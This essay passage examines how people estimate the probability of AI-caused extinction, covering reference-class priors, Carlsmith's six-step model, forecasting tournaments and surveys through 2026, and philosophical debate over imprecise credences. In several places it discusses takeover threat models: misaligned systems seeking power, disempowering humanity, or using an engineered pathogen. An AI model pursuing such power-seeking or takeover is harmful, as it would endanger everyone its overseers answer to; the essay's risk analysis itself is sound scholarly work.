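Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* looks for a substitute for the missing base rate in reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. It uses each class to produce a prior, a starting estimate made before considering arguments specific to AI. The priors for AI causing extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

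Most of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of reference class. One class covers what happens to other species when a much more capable one appears, as when humans reached new continents and large animals died out. Its figures run from zero to 67%, with a weighted mean of 6.7%. Another covers threats that people have already proposed as causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons. Its highest figure is 0.056%, and its weighted mean is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower than the first class's mean.

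A third class consists of earlier inventions that looked threatening. None of them wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends on how many there were and on what we assumed before counting. Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior for an unknown rate, under which the chance that the next invention causes extinction, after n that did not, is

0.5 / (n + 1)

A list of 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, and a list of seven gives about 6%. These are close to the lowest and highest figures for this class. Another common prior gives 1 / (n + 2), which roughly doubles both. We can't use data to determine which prior is right, because anyone able to draw up such a list has ancestors who survived everything on it.

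Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff agrees that this happens but thinks the exercise is still useful because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who thinks the fate of other animals is the best guide should be much more worried than someone who thinks asteroids are.

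The document's average probabilities of extinction range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on the method of averaging, so all are below 5%. Its priors for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%. The 5% at the bottom of that range is a share of resources, not a probability of extinction, so its match with the 5% in "5% to 95%" is a coincidence.

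### Chains of uncertain steps

When an event has no close precedent, a researcher can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews this approach, in the form of fault trees, alongside opinion polls, simple models and philosophical analysis, and finds benefits and limitations in each. The best-known example for AI is Carlsmith's report, which supplied the six steps in Bates's essay. The report estimates the probability by 2070 of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

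The table gives Carlsmith's original figures and shows how their product changes when the first five move up or down together. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | 20 points lower | 10 points lower | Carlsmith | 10 points higher | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of advanced AI becomes feasible | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
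| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
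| **Product** | **0.5%** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** | **25%** |

If one person is ten percentage points above Carlsmith on each of five questions and another is ten points below, they would probably think they nearly agree, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than six. With gaps of twenty points either side, the factor is more than fifty. A person who is optimistic on one question may well be optimistic on the others, in which case fewer of their errors cancel out than if the errors were unrelated.

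The products in the table are far below the top of the 5% to 95% range. Six steps have to average about 99% to give a total of 95%, and 89% to give even 50%. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance gets a total of 1.6%, so being unsure about every step leads to a total far below 50%.

That result depends on how the argument is laid out. Carlsmith lists steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. If we instead list six things that must all go right for people to survive, and give each a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 98.4%. Neither layout is neutral. A participant in a forecasting tournament suspected that Carlsmith's layout tends to produce totals of around 5% because people don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give later steps probabilities too close to 50%.

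### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Wide disagreement might only mean that people have not heard one another's arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this in a tournament, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their figures. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for writing persuasive arguments.

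One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. The middle 90% of superforecasters' and experts' answers, excluding seven answers of exactly zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%.

Months of argument hardly changed this. Karger and colleagues say that the result would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, on questions so distant that they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which supports this explanation.

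Many of the written arguments were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Sceptics asked why an AI system would spend resources on hunting down people in deserts, on small islands and in uncontacted tribes. Others replied that it might use an engineered pathogen. The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, but this accounts for only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, compared with 0.225% and 2% in the same groups' earlier forecasts of AI-caused extinction.

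There are reasons to distrust both medians. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Their answers may partly reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is. Readers of the summary pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have pulled people towards that number. Some participants remembered careless answers, including a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050, which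 is impossible.

We cannot yet tell from short-term questions which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. The experts' accuracy on these questions was not meaningfully related to their estimates of long-term risk. Among members of the public who answered the same questions, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates, but that is weak evidence about an event unlike any in the test.

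The institute then ran a smaller study with people from the two extremes. The concerned group, all experts, initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at about 0.1%. By the end, their estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

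### Surveys since 2023

The largest survey of researchers, in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked about the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Half of the respondents said 5% or less, which means the other half averaged at least about 24%, so neither figure describes a typical researcher very well.

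In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5% and the highest was 95%, so "5% to 95%" exactly describes the range of the group's answers, although each person gave a single number.

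People who think the danger is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it, so we would expect a group like this to give high estimates. One critic also complained that the organisers invited people who already shared much of their outlook and gave them essays to read beforehand. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of the material. Some respondents distinguished sharply between the two outcomes in the question, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

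A broader panel gives lower figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in May and June 2026 these experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid enough that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

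Extinction would almost always count as a catastrophe of this kind, but most such catastrophes would leave survivors. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster rated AI-caused extinction about a sixth as likely as an AI catastrophe that killed 10% of people. Applying that ratio to the panel turns a 10% chance of catastrophe into a little under 2% for extinction. The conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a different group, but it suggests that many of these experts would put extinction below 5% even assuming rapid progress.

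| Survey | Group | Event | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 3% |
| Follow-up study | Sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Follow-up study | Concerned experts | Same | 20% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
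| Summit, February 2026 | People working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Estimates are much higher for less extreme events. The same panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In a late-2025 study, 272 AI experts estimated that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Such figures don't support a 5% floor for extinction, because they include events far less severe than extinction.

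### Percentages and odds

An experiment alongside the 2022 tournament showed how much an answer can depend on the form of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" after reading examples of other chances, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

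The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The very small numbers in the examples may have lowered the answers, just as the percentage scale may have raised the original ones. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write "1%" on a percentage scale because it looks like the smallest acceptable answer, while a scale of odds offers many smaller ones.

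An institute staff member thought that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only the public. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

Someone who picks 5% as the low end of a range because it sounds low may not have considered 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Restating the range in odds is an easy check. A range of "5% to 95%" implies a risk of "at least 1 in 20", which may sound much higher to the person than what they meant.

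### The two ends of the range

A person who knew nothing about a probability could rule out no value between 0% and 100%. "5% to 95%" rules out values below 5% and above 95%, but many informed people give estimates there. More than half of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave estimates below 5%, as did more than half of its AI experts. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.99%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk at over 95%.

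The range "5% to 95%" leaves out a strip at each end, each five percentage points wide. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, the lower strip is much wider than the upper one. Going from one in a million to 5% multiplies the probability by 50,000, while going from 5% to 95% multiplies it by 19. Measured this way, most of the disagreement in the tournament was therefore below 5%.

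On a logarithmic scale of probability, 95% and 99.99% are almost the same point, so disagreement at the high end is hard to see. Odds show differences equally well at both ends. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19, 95% is 19 to 1, and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1. We can then measure the gap between two estimates by the likelihood ratio that new evidence would need to move a person from one to the other.

| Change in credence | Likelihood ratio needed |
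|---|---|
| From 3% (median AI expert, 2022) to 5% | 1.7 |
| From 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) to 5% | 14 |
| From 5% to 95% | 361 |
| From 95% to 99.99% (Yampolskiy) | 526 |
| From 1 in 10,000 (lowest reference-class prior) to 5% | 526 |

Moving from 95% to Yampolskiy's estimate would take more evidence than moving from 5% to 95%. The median AI expert's estimate in 2022 was just outside the range, and a modest argument could bring it inside. The median superforecaster would need much stronger evidence to move into the range.

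Differences among very small probabilities have little effect on a person's overall probability. Someone who gives half their credence to a risk of 10% and half to a risk of one in a million has an overall probability of about 5%. Raising the one in a million to one in a thousand brings it only to 5.05%. Ignoring the difference between tiny chances may therefore barely change the average, but a range that starts at 5% still leaves out lower probabilities that the speaker thinks possible.

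### Errors in the argument itself

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a general reason to distrust very small estimates in a paper on unlikely disasters with very high stakes. Their examples included the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A calculation may put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but the chance that the calculation rests on a mistake is usually much higher than that. The overall probability is

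P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose someone has an argument that the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1%. They are 90% confident in the argument and would put the risk at 20% if they learned it was flawed. Their overall probability is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.1%. That is about twenty-one times the original estimate, though still below 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

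The result reaches 5% if they put the risk at 49% when the argument fails, or if their confidence in the argument drops to about 75%. Neither assumption is absurd for a subject with so little evidence, but both need a defence. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the risk is about 50%, because there may be other reasons to think people will survive. If confidence stays at 90%, the overall probability can't exceed 10.1%, even if extinction is certain whenever the argument fails.

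The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone with an argument for a 99.9% risk, the same 90% confidence and the same fallback of 20% arrives at an overall probability of about 92%. To stay above 95%, they need to be at least 94% sure that the argument is sound. On these figures, allowing for error brings the pessimist's estimate below 95% but leaves the optimist's below 5%, because the 20% fallback is much closer to the optimist's original figure than to the pessimist's. With a fallback of 50%, both estimates would be just inside the range.

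The 20% is an estimate too, and may itself rest on a mistaken argument. Anyone who uses the calculation therefore still has to judge how dangerous AI would look without their favourite argument.

### What would justify 5% and 95%

A floor of 5% means that no lower estimate is reasonable. Showing this is harder than showing that 5% is a good guess. An argument for the floor could rest on three claims: by 2100 somebody builds AI powerful enough to kill everyone, people then lose control of it, and everyone dies as a result. If the lowest reasonable probability for each claim, given the earlier ones, is 37%, the product is about 5%.

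The first claim is easier to defend now than it was in 2022, when the superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In February 2026 the median respondent at the Summit on Existential Security expected an even chance of AGI by 2033, although that group is hardly neutral either. The third claim is the weak point. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, but he puts the chance of literal extinction within 300 years of a takeover at only around 25%. His colleague Buck Shlegeris mostly agrees, and puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Multiplying the 35% by the 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

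Those are the best guesses of people who are more worried than most. If half of each figure is also reasonable, the product falls to 2.2%, and 5% is too high to be the low end of the range. Someone who wants to keep 5% as the low end has to show why the lower figures are mistaken, for example by arguing that an AI system in control of the world would use up or poison the whole environment, so that remote communities would die without being hunted down. Loss of control doesn't need the third claim, so two probabilities of only 22% each are enough to reach 5%.

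The 95% ceiling is easier to defend. It requires only that the ways people might survive add up to at least 5%. Governments might stop the most dangerous projects, alignment might turn out to be easy, or an AI system that took over might leave some people alone. Three independent chances of 2% each would be enough. A person who puts the risk above 95% has to rule out all of these possibilities almost completely. Even someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone must be more than 95% sure that somebody will build it to put the risk that high.

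Extending the range to 95% needs more justification than stopping at 40%. Freitas-Groff finds that most reference classes don't support odds of doom greater than even, and the history of inventions is mild evidence against a very high figure. If each of seven threatening inventions had carried a 48% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all seven. A case for 95% therefore has to rest on what is special about AI. The argument might be that current training methods give systems aims that nobody chose, that a system much smarter than people could defeat any attempt to correct it, and that people would have no second chance. A speaker who gives this whole argument a one-in-twenty chance of being right, and would put the risk at 95% or more if it were right, has a reason to set the top of a 90% range at 95%.

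For extinction by 2100, the published evidence supports a ceiling of about 95% much better than a floor of 5%. A speaker who wants to include most informed opinion would have to lower the floor to well below 1%, which would make the range asymmetrical and harder to say in conversation.

### Other people's disagreement and one's own range

The spread of expert estimates is not a reliable measure of one's own uncertainty. Experts can give widely different numbers even if each is sure of their own, or they might all say 50% because none of them has any idea.

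Other people's views are evidence, and a Bayesian usually responds to evidence by moving their estimate, as Hinton does in his public figures. Someone who trusted the two groups in the follow-up study equally could average their final estimates of 0.12% and 20% to get 10%, or take the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did, to get 1.7%. The two results differ sixfold, but each is a single number. The disagreement also gives that person reason to expect that further argument could change their estimate, and so to call it less resilient.

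How far a forecaster should move towards other people's estimates depends on whether those people know something the forecaster doesn't. Philosophers disagree about how far to move even when two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Some think each should move a long way towards the other, while others think whoever actually reasoned correctly need not move. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, wrote that he saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't already know. He thought many of the changes of mind might have been "the blind leading the blind". If he was right, another participant's estimate of 0.01% gave him little new information about AI.

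The number of people who hold a view also matters less if they got it from the same source. Experts who read the same list of earlier estimates, on which 5% appeared four times, did not arrive at 5% independently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes online debate about the subject as increasingly tribal, with people calling one another "doomers" and "accelerationists". Someone who adopts a camp's whole outlook adds little evidence beyond what its first members supplied.

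People can also be wrong about what others think. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. A worried speaker who widens their range to include everyone else's estimates may therefore still set the floor too high. Those who predicted other people's views best gave lower estimates of risk. Some readers take this as a sign of better judgement, but the superforecasters were better at predicting views because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

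Someone who has read both sides may find no reason to trust one group more than the other, and the two groups scored equally on the 38 resolved questions. They can weight the groups equally and calculate an average. But they may think equal weights are as arbitrary as any others, and see no basis in the evidence for choosing between 0.12%, 20% and the values in between. If they decline to choose weights, they can report only the range.

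## Holding a range as a belief, and the objections to it

A person who declines to weight the rival estimates may still have a definite belief that no single number describes. The theory of imprecise credence represents such a belief as a set of probabilities. Its defenders think a set is sometimes the right response to weak evidence, while its critics think a rational person always has a single probability. If the critics are right, someone who gives "5% to 95%" as their own credence has not finished working out what they believe.

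### A committee of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for every event, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. If every member thinks one event is more likely than another, so does the person, but if they disagree, the person has no view on which is more likely. If the person's range for extinction from AI is 5% to 95%, the least worried member says 5%, the most worried says 95%, and the members' estimates are not combined into a single number.

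The committee contains more information than the range. Suppose the person's range is 5% to 95% for extinction and 6% to 96% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so on their own they don't show which event the person considers more likely. But extinction is one form of that catastrophe, so neither the person nor any member of the committee can rate extinction as more likely than the catastrophe.

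The philosopher Isaac Levi, who began defending this kind of belief in the 1970s, required the set to have no gaps. If it contains 5% and 95%, it must also contain every weighted average of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he thought that someone torn between two views should not rule out possible compromises in advance. But averaging two views can lose an assumption they share. Suppose disaster requires two safeguards to fail. One view gives each safeguard a one-in-three chance of failing, another gives each two in three, and the failures are independent on both views. An even mixture of the two gives each safeguard a 50% chance of failing and puts the chance of a double failure at 5/18, or about 28%. Independent failures would make that chance 25%, so the failures are not independent under the mixture.

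Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probability", treated the lower and upper probabilities as buying and selling prices, like the 5-cent and 95-cent prices described earlier. An orthodox Bayesian sets both prices the same, since anyone who thinks a ticket is worth less than 50 cents should be glad to sell one for 50 cents. A person with a range can turn down both sides of the bet, as someone suspending judgement might. Walley thought that such prices usually describe a person's beliefs incompletely, so a wide gap doesn't prove that there is nothing more to find out about those beliefs.

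Levi distinguished a belief that has no exact value from an exact belief that the person holding it can't fully identify. The second idea is usually associated with the mathematician I. J. Good, who placed a precise probability inside a "black box" that the person learns about only through judgements such as "this is more likely than that". A speaker in that position has an exact p(doom), and patient questioning could get closer to it. Levi's speaker has concluded after careful thought, in "a very clear and cool judgement", that any exact number would be arbitrary. The main objections to imprecise credence are objections to Levi's position.

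### Evidence too thin for a number

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the main argument for imprecision with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, the second holds black and white marbles in unknown proportion, and the third holds marbles of unknown colours. The probability of drawing black from the first urn is 50%. Many people would also say 50% for the second, because they have no reason to favour either colour. But this reasoning gives no stable answer for the third. Black gets 50% if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but about 9% if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

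Extinction from AI is more like the third urn. If we give each possibility an equal share, extinction gets 50% when the possibilities are extinction and survival, but 33% when we divide survival into futures that people control and futures that they don't. The averages calculated earlier had the same problem, since they depended on whether we spread credence evenly over the chance itself or over its logarithm.

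The philosopher James Joyce concludes that it is a mistake to insist on a number at all. He would give the first urn a probability of 50% and the second a wide set of probabilities. Imprecise credences, he writes, are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) rejects this view but gives an example in its favour. A stranger in the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and there is no obvious symmetry from which to work out a probability. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific.

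Ranges can also come from precise beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence will be built this century and a 50% chance that the best available alignment methods will be inadequate for it, but has no idea how the two are related. By the laws of probability, the chance of both is between 10% (the sum of the two probabilities minus one) and 50% (the smaller of the two). It would be 30% if the two were independent, but that is a further claim about the world, for which this person has no evidence.

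An experiment suggests that many people treat known and unknown chances differently. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities makes both choices best for someone who only wants to maximise expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Someone with an imprecise credence can make both choices by avoiding the bets whose chances are unknown. The experiment doesn't prove that people are right to do this. They may suspect that whoever filled the urn is trying to cheat them, and a Bayesian with precise probabilities can share that suspicion.

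Even if the evidence requires a set of probabilities, we need a way to decide which ones belong in it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed rating the reliability of each probability and keeping those above some threshold. In one of their examples, a spectator at a tennis match has never heard of either player. In another, the spectator has heard that one player is far better, but not which one. In both matches, the chance that the first server wins could be almost anything, but the second spectator has good reason to take the high and low values more seriously than the middle. Both spectators could say "5% to 95%", but the second closely resembles person A, who thought extinction either very unlikely or very likely depending on how hard alignment is.

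Some defenders of precision answer that 50% already expresses suspended judgement, though the third urn makes it hard to say what we should be giving 50% to. Another answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, is that evidence always supports a precise credence, but people with limited brains are not obliged to work it out. Carr (2019) proposes treating the difficulty as uncertainty about what one ought to believe. A person who can't tell whether the evidence supports 5% or 95% would then spread their credence over those possibilities, and could average them into a single figure. This avoids imprecision only if the person has some basis for the weights, and defenders of imprecise credence deny that they do.

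Elga requires a rational person to hold exactly one probability, but allows that two rational people with the same evidence might hold different ones. One could say 5% and the other 95%, without either having to say "5% to 95%".

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection concerns how a person with a range should act. It relies on bets, which somebody must be alive to settle, so suppose that a speaker has the same range, 5% to 95%, for a harmless event, such as a coin of unknown bias landing heads. Bet A pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Bet B pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers Bet A and then immediately offers Bet B. The speaker knows from the start that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about the event between the offers.

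If the event has probability p, the expected values are

Bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

As p goes from 5% to 95%, the expected value of A falls from +$13.75 to −$8.75 and that of B rises from −$8.75 to +$13.75. The committee is split over each bet, so it seems permissible to refuse A and then to refuse B. But the two bets together guarantee a profit of $5, which anyone who refuses both gives up. A person with a single probability never refuses both, because A is worth taking whenever p is below 60% and B whenever p is above 40%.

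Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets and finds a fault in each. Under one rule, the speaker would bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 50%. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 50%, it is strange to say that it justifies betting as if the probability were exactly 50%.

A second possibility is that the speaker's choices narrow the range. Refusing A would commit the speaker to a probability of at least 60%, and a range of 60% to 95% makes B attractive. Elga replies that the speaker would then be changing beliefs without evidence. Someone unsure whether it will rain might reasonably put on either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, and putting on the poncho is no reason to become more confident of rain.

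The speaker could instead keep the range and plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga asks why the plan should matter once A has been refused. The speaker cares only about consequences, and accepting or refusing B has the same consequences whether the speaker has refused A or was never offered it. Elga raises the same objection to rules that call refusing both irrational but allow each refusal on its own.

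Levi accepted that a rational person could refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that permit refusing both. Sarah Moss compares the speaker's position to a moral dilemma, in which a person is torn between two actions that each have something in their favour.

On another reply, the speaker accepts both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule of judging each option by its lowest expected value in the range. A speaker who follows this rule and looks ahead can predict their own choice at the second bet. After accepting A, they will accept B, because doing so guarantees $5, while refusing could have an expected value as low as −$8.75. After refusing A, they will refuse B, because B's expected value could be as low as −$8.75 and refusing it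 guarantees zero. The choice at the first bet is therefore between a certain $5 and a certain zero, so the speaker takes A. Chandler makes a similar point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the argument does not refute this rule, but added that, oddly, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

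Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection also fails if an imprecise credence is vague in the way that "tall" is. There is no exact height at which people become tall, but anyone taller than a tall person is certainly tall. Similarly, it may be vague which probability the speaker has, though every candidate recommends at least one of the bets. The speaker should then definitely accept a bet, but it would be indefinite which one. This view is closer to orthodoxy than Levi wanted.

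The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a problem with someone's choices needn't mean their beliefs are at fault. People who can't rank two very different goods, such as a career in medicine and one in music, can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Few would conclude from this that everyone must be able to rank all goods precisely.

Elga's bets show that people with wide ranges can end up worse off than they needed to be if they consider each decision separately. A government that puts the probability that AI is dangerous at 5% to 95% might reject one programme that benefits it only if AI is safe and another that benefits it only if AI is dangerous, even though adopting both would certainly leave it better off. It could avoid this by considering the programmes together, without first agreeing on a single probability.

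### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something normally leaves a person's beliefs at least as definite as before. With imprecise credences, learning the answer to a question can widen the range of probabilities, whatever the answer is. Statisticians call this dilation. Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld reported an example to Good in the 1960s or early 1970s, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman's *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) gives conditions under which it occurs.

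The philosopher Roger White drew attention to the problem in 2010 with a painted coin. Suppose your range for a claim X is 5% to 95%. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. The friend then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "X" showing.

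The coin landed heads if X is true, because "X" is then on the heads side, and tails if X is false. Your credence in heads must now match your credence in X, so it has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 5% to 95%. If "not X" had landed face up, your credence in heads would have matched your credence in not X, which is also 5% to 95%. So you knew before looking that you would end up with this range.

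Something similar can happen with testimony. Suppose past tests give you exactly a 50% credence that a company's safety test had a bad result. An insider then says that it did. You know that the insider either always tells the truth or always says the opposite, but your credence that they tell the truth ranges from 5% to 95%. Your credence in a bad result now has the same range, as it would if the insider had said that the test went well.

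White argues that this breaks a plausible rule about future beliefs. If you know that you will soon have a certain credence for good reasons, you should have it already. The rule implies that you should have had a range of 5% to 95% for heads before looking, which is absurd for a fair coin. Defenders reply that every committee member obeys the rule. A member who gives X a probability of 95% goes to 95% for heads if "X" is showing and to 5% if "not X" is, and these average to 50%. The committee's range for heads is also the same in both cases, but its members' beliefs differ, since those who think X likely now think heads likely if "X" is showing and unlikely if "not X" is.

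That answers the charge of inconsistency, but dilation still has a drawback. Before looking, you would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. After looking, you would pay at most 5 cents. If you want the ticket, you therefore have a reason not to look. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a well-known Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a final decision. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether a different updating rule or a restriction on the permitted sets could avoid the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they have also tried to rescue part of the result about free information.

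White's case depends on someone combining a fair coin with a claim about which you know almost nothing, and most evidence about AI doesn't have that structure. But someone who can't tell whether a source is honest, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to, may reasonably feel less sure after learning what the source said or how the test came out.

### Ranges that never learn

A person with a maximally wide range has the opposite problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose the set contains every probability from 0% to 100%. Evidence changes each probability by Bayes' rule, except for 0% and 100%, which express certainty and stay fixed. But for every value in between, some probability in the set started at the right place to end up there, so the range is still 0% to 100%, however strong the evidence was.

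Vallinder adapts an example from Joyce in which a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in a thousand tosses. This looks like excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair, but a person who started with every possible opinion about its bias still has a range of 0% to 100% for heads on the next toss. Joyce accepts this result, saying that someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how tosses should change their mind. Walley took a similar view. He thought that total ignorance was a trivial state of belief and not much use in practice, but that evidence can still narrow the range for someone who starts close to it.

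Trimming the ends isn't always enough. Vallinder proves that if we limit the starting credences to an interval such as 5% to 95% but allow every possible degree of stubbornness within it, the range can never become narrower than that interval. One member might start at 94.5%, with an opinion as firm as if they had already seen 88,000 tosses. The thousand new tosses move that member only to 94%. A longer run would move them further, but the set also contains members who are even more stubborn. The committee's range therefore never narrows, even though each member would eventually get close to the truth.

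Limiting the weight of each member's starting opinion can prevent inertia. Suppose the members still start anywhere from 5% to 95%, but each starting opinion carries only as much weight as two tosses. After the same thousand tosses, the most pessimistic and most optimistic members put heads at 49.9% and 50.1%. A very wide range can therefore narrow quickly as evidence comes in. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences.

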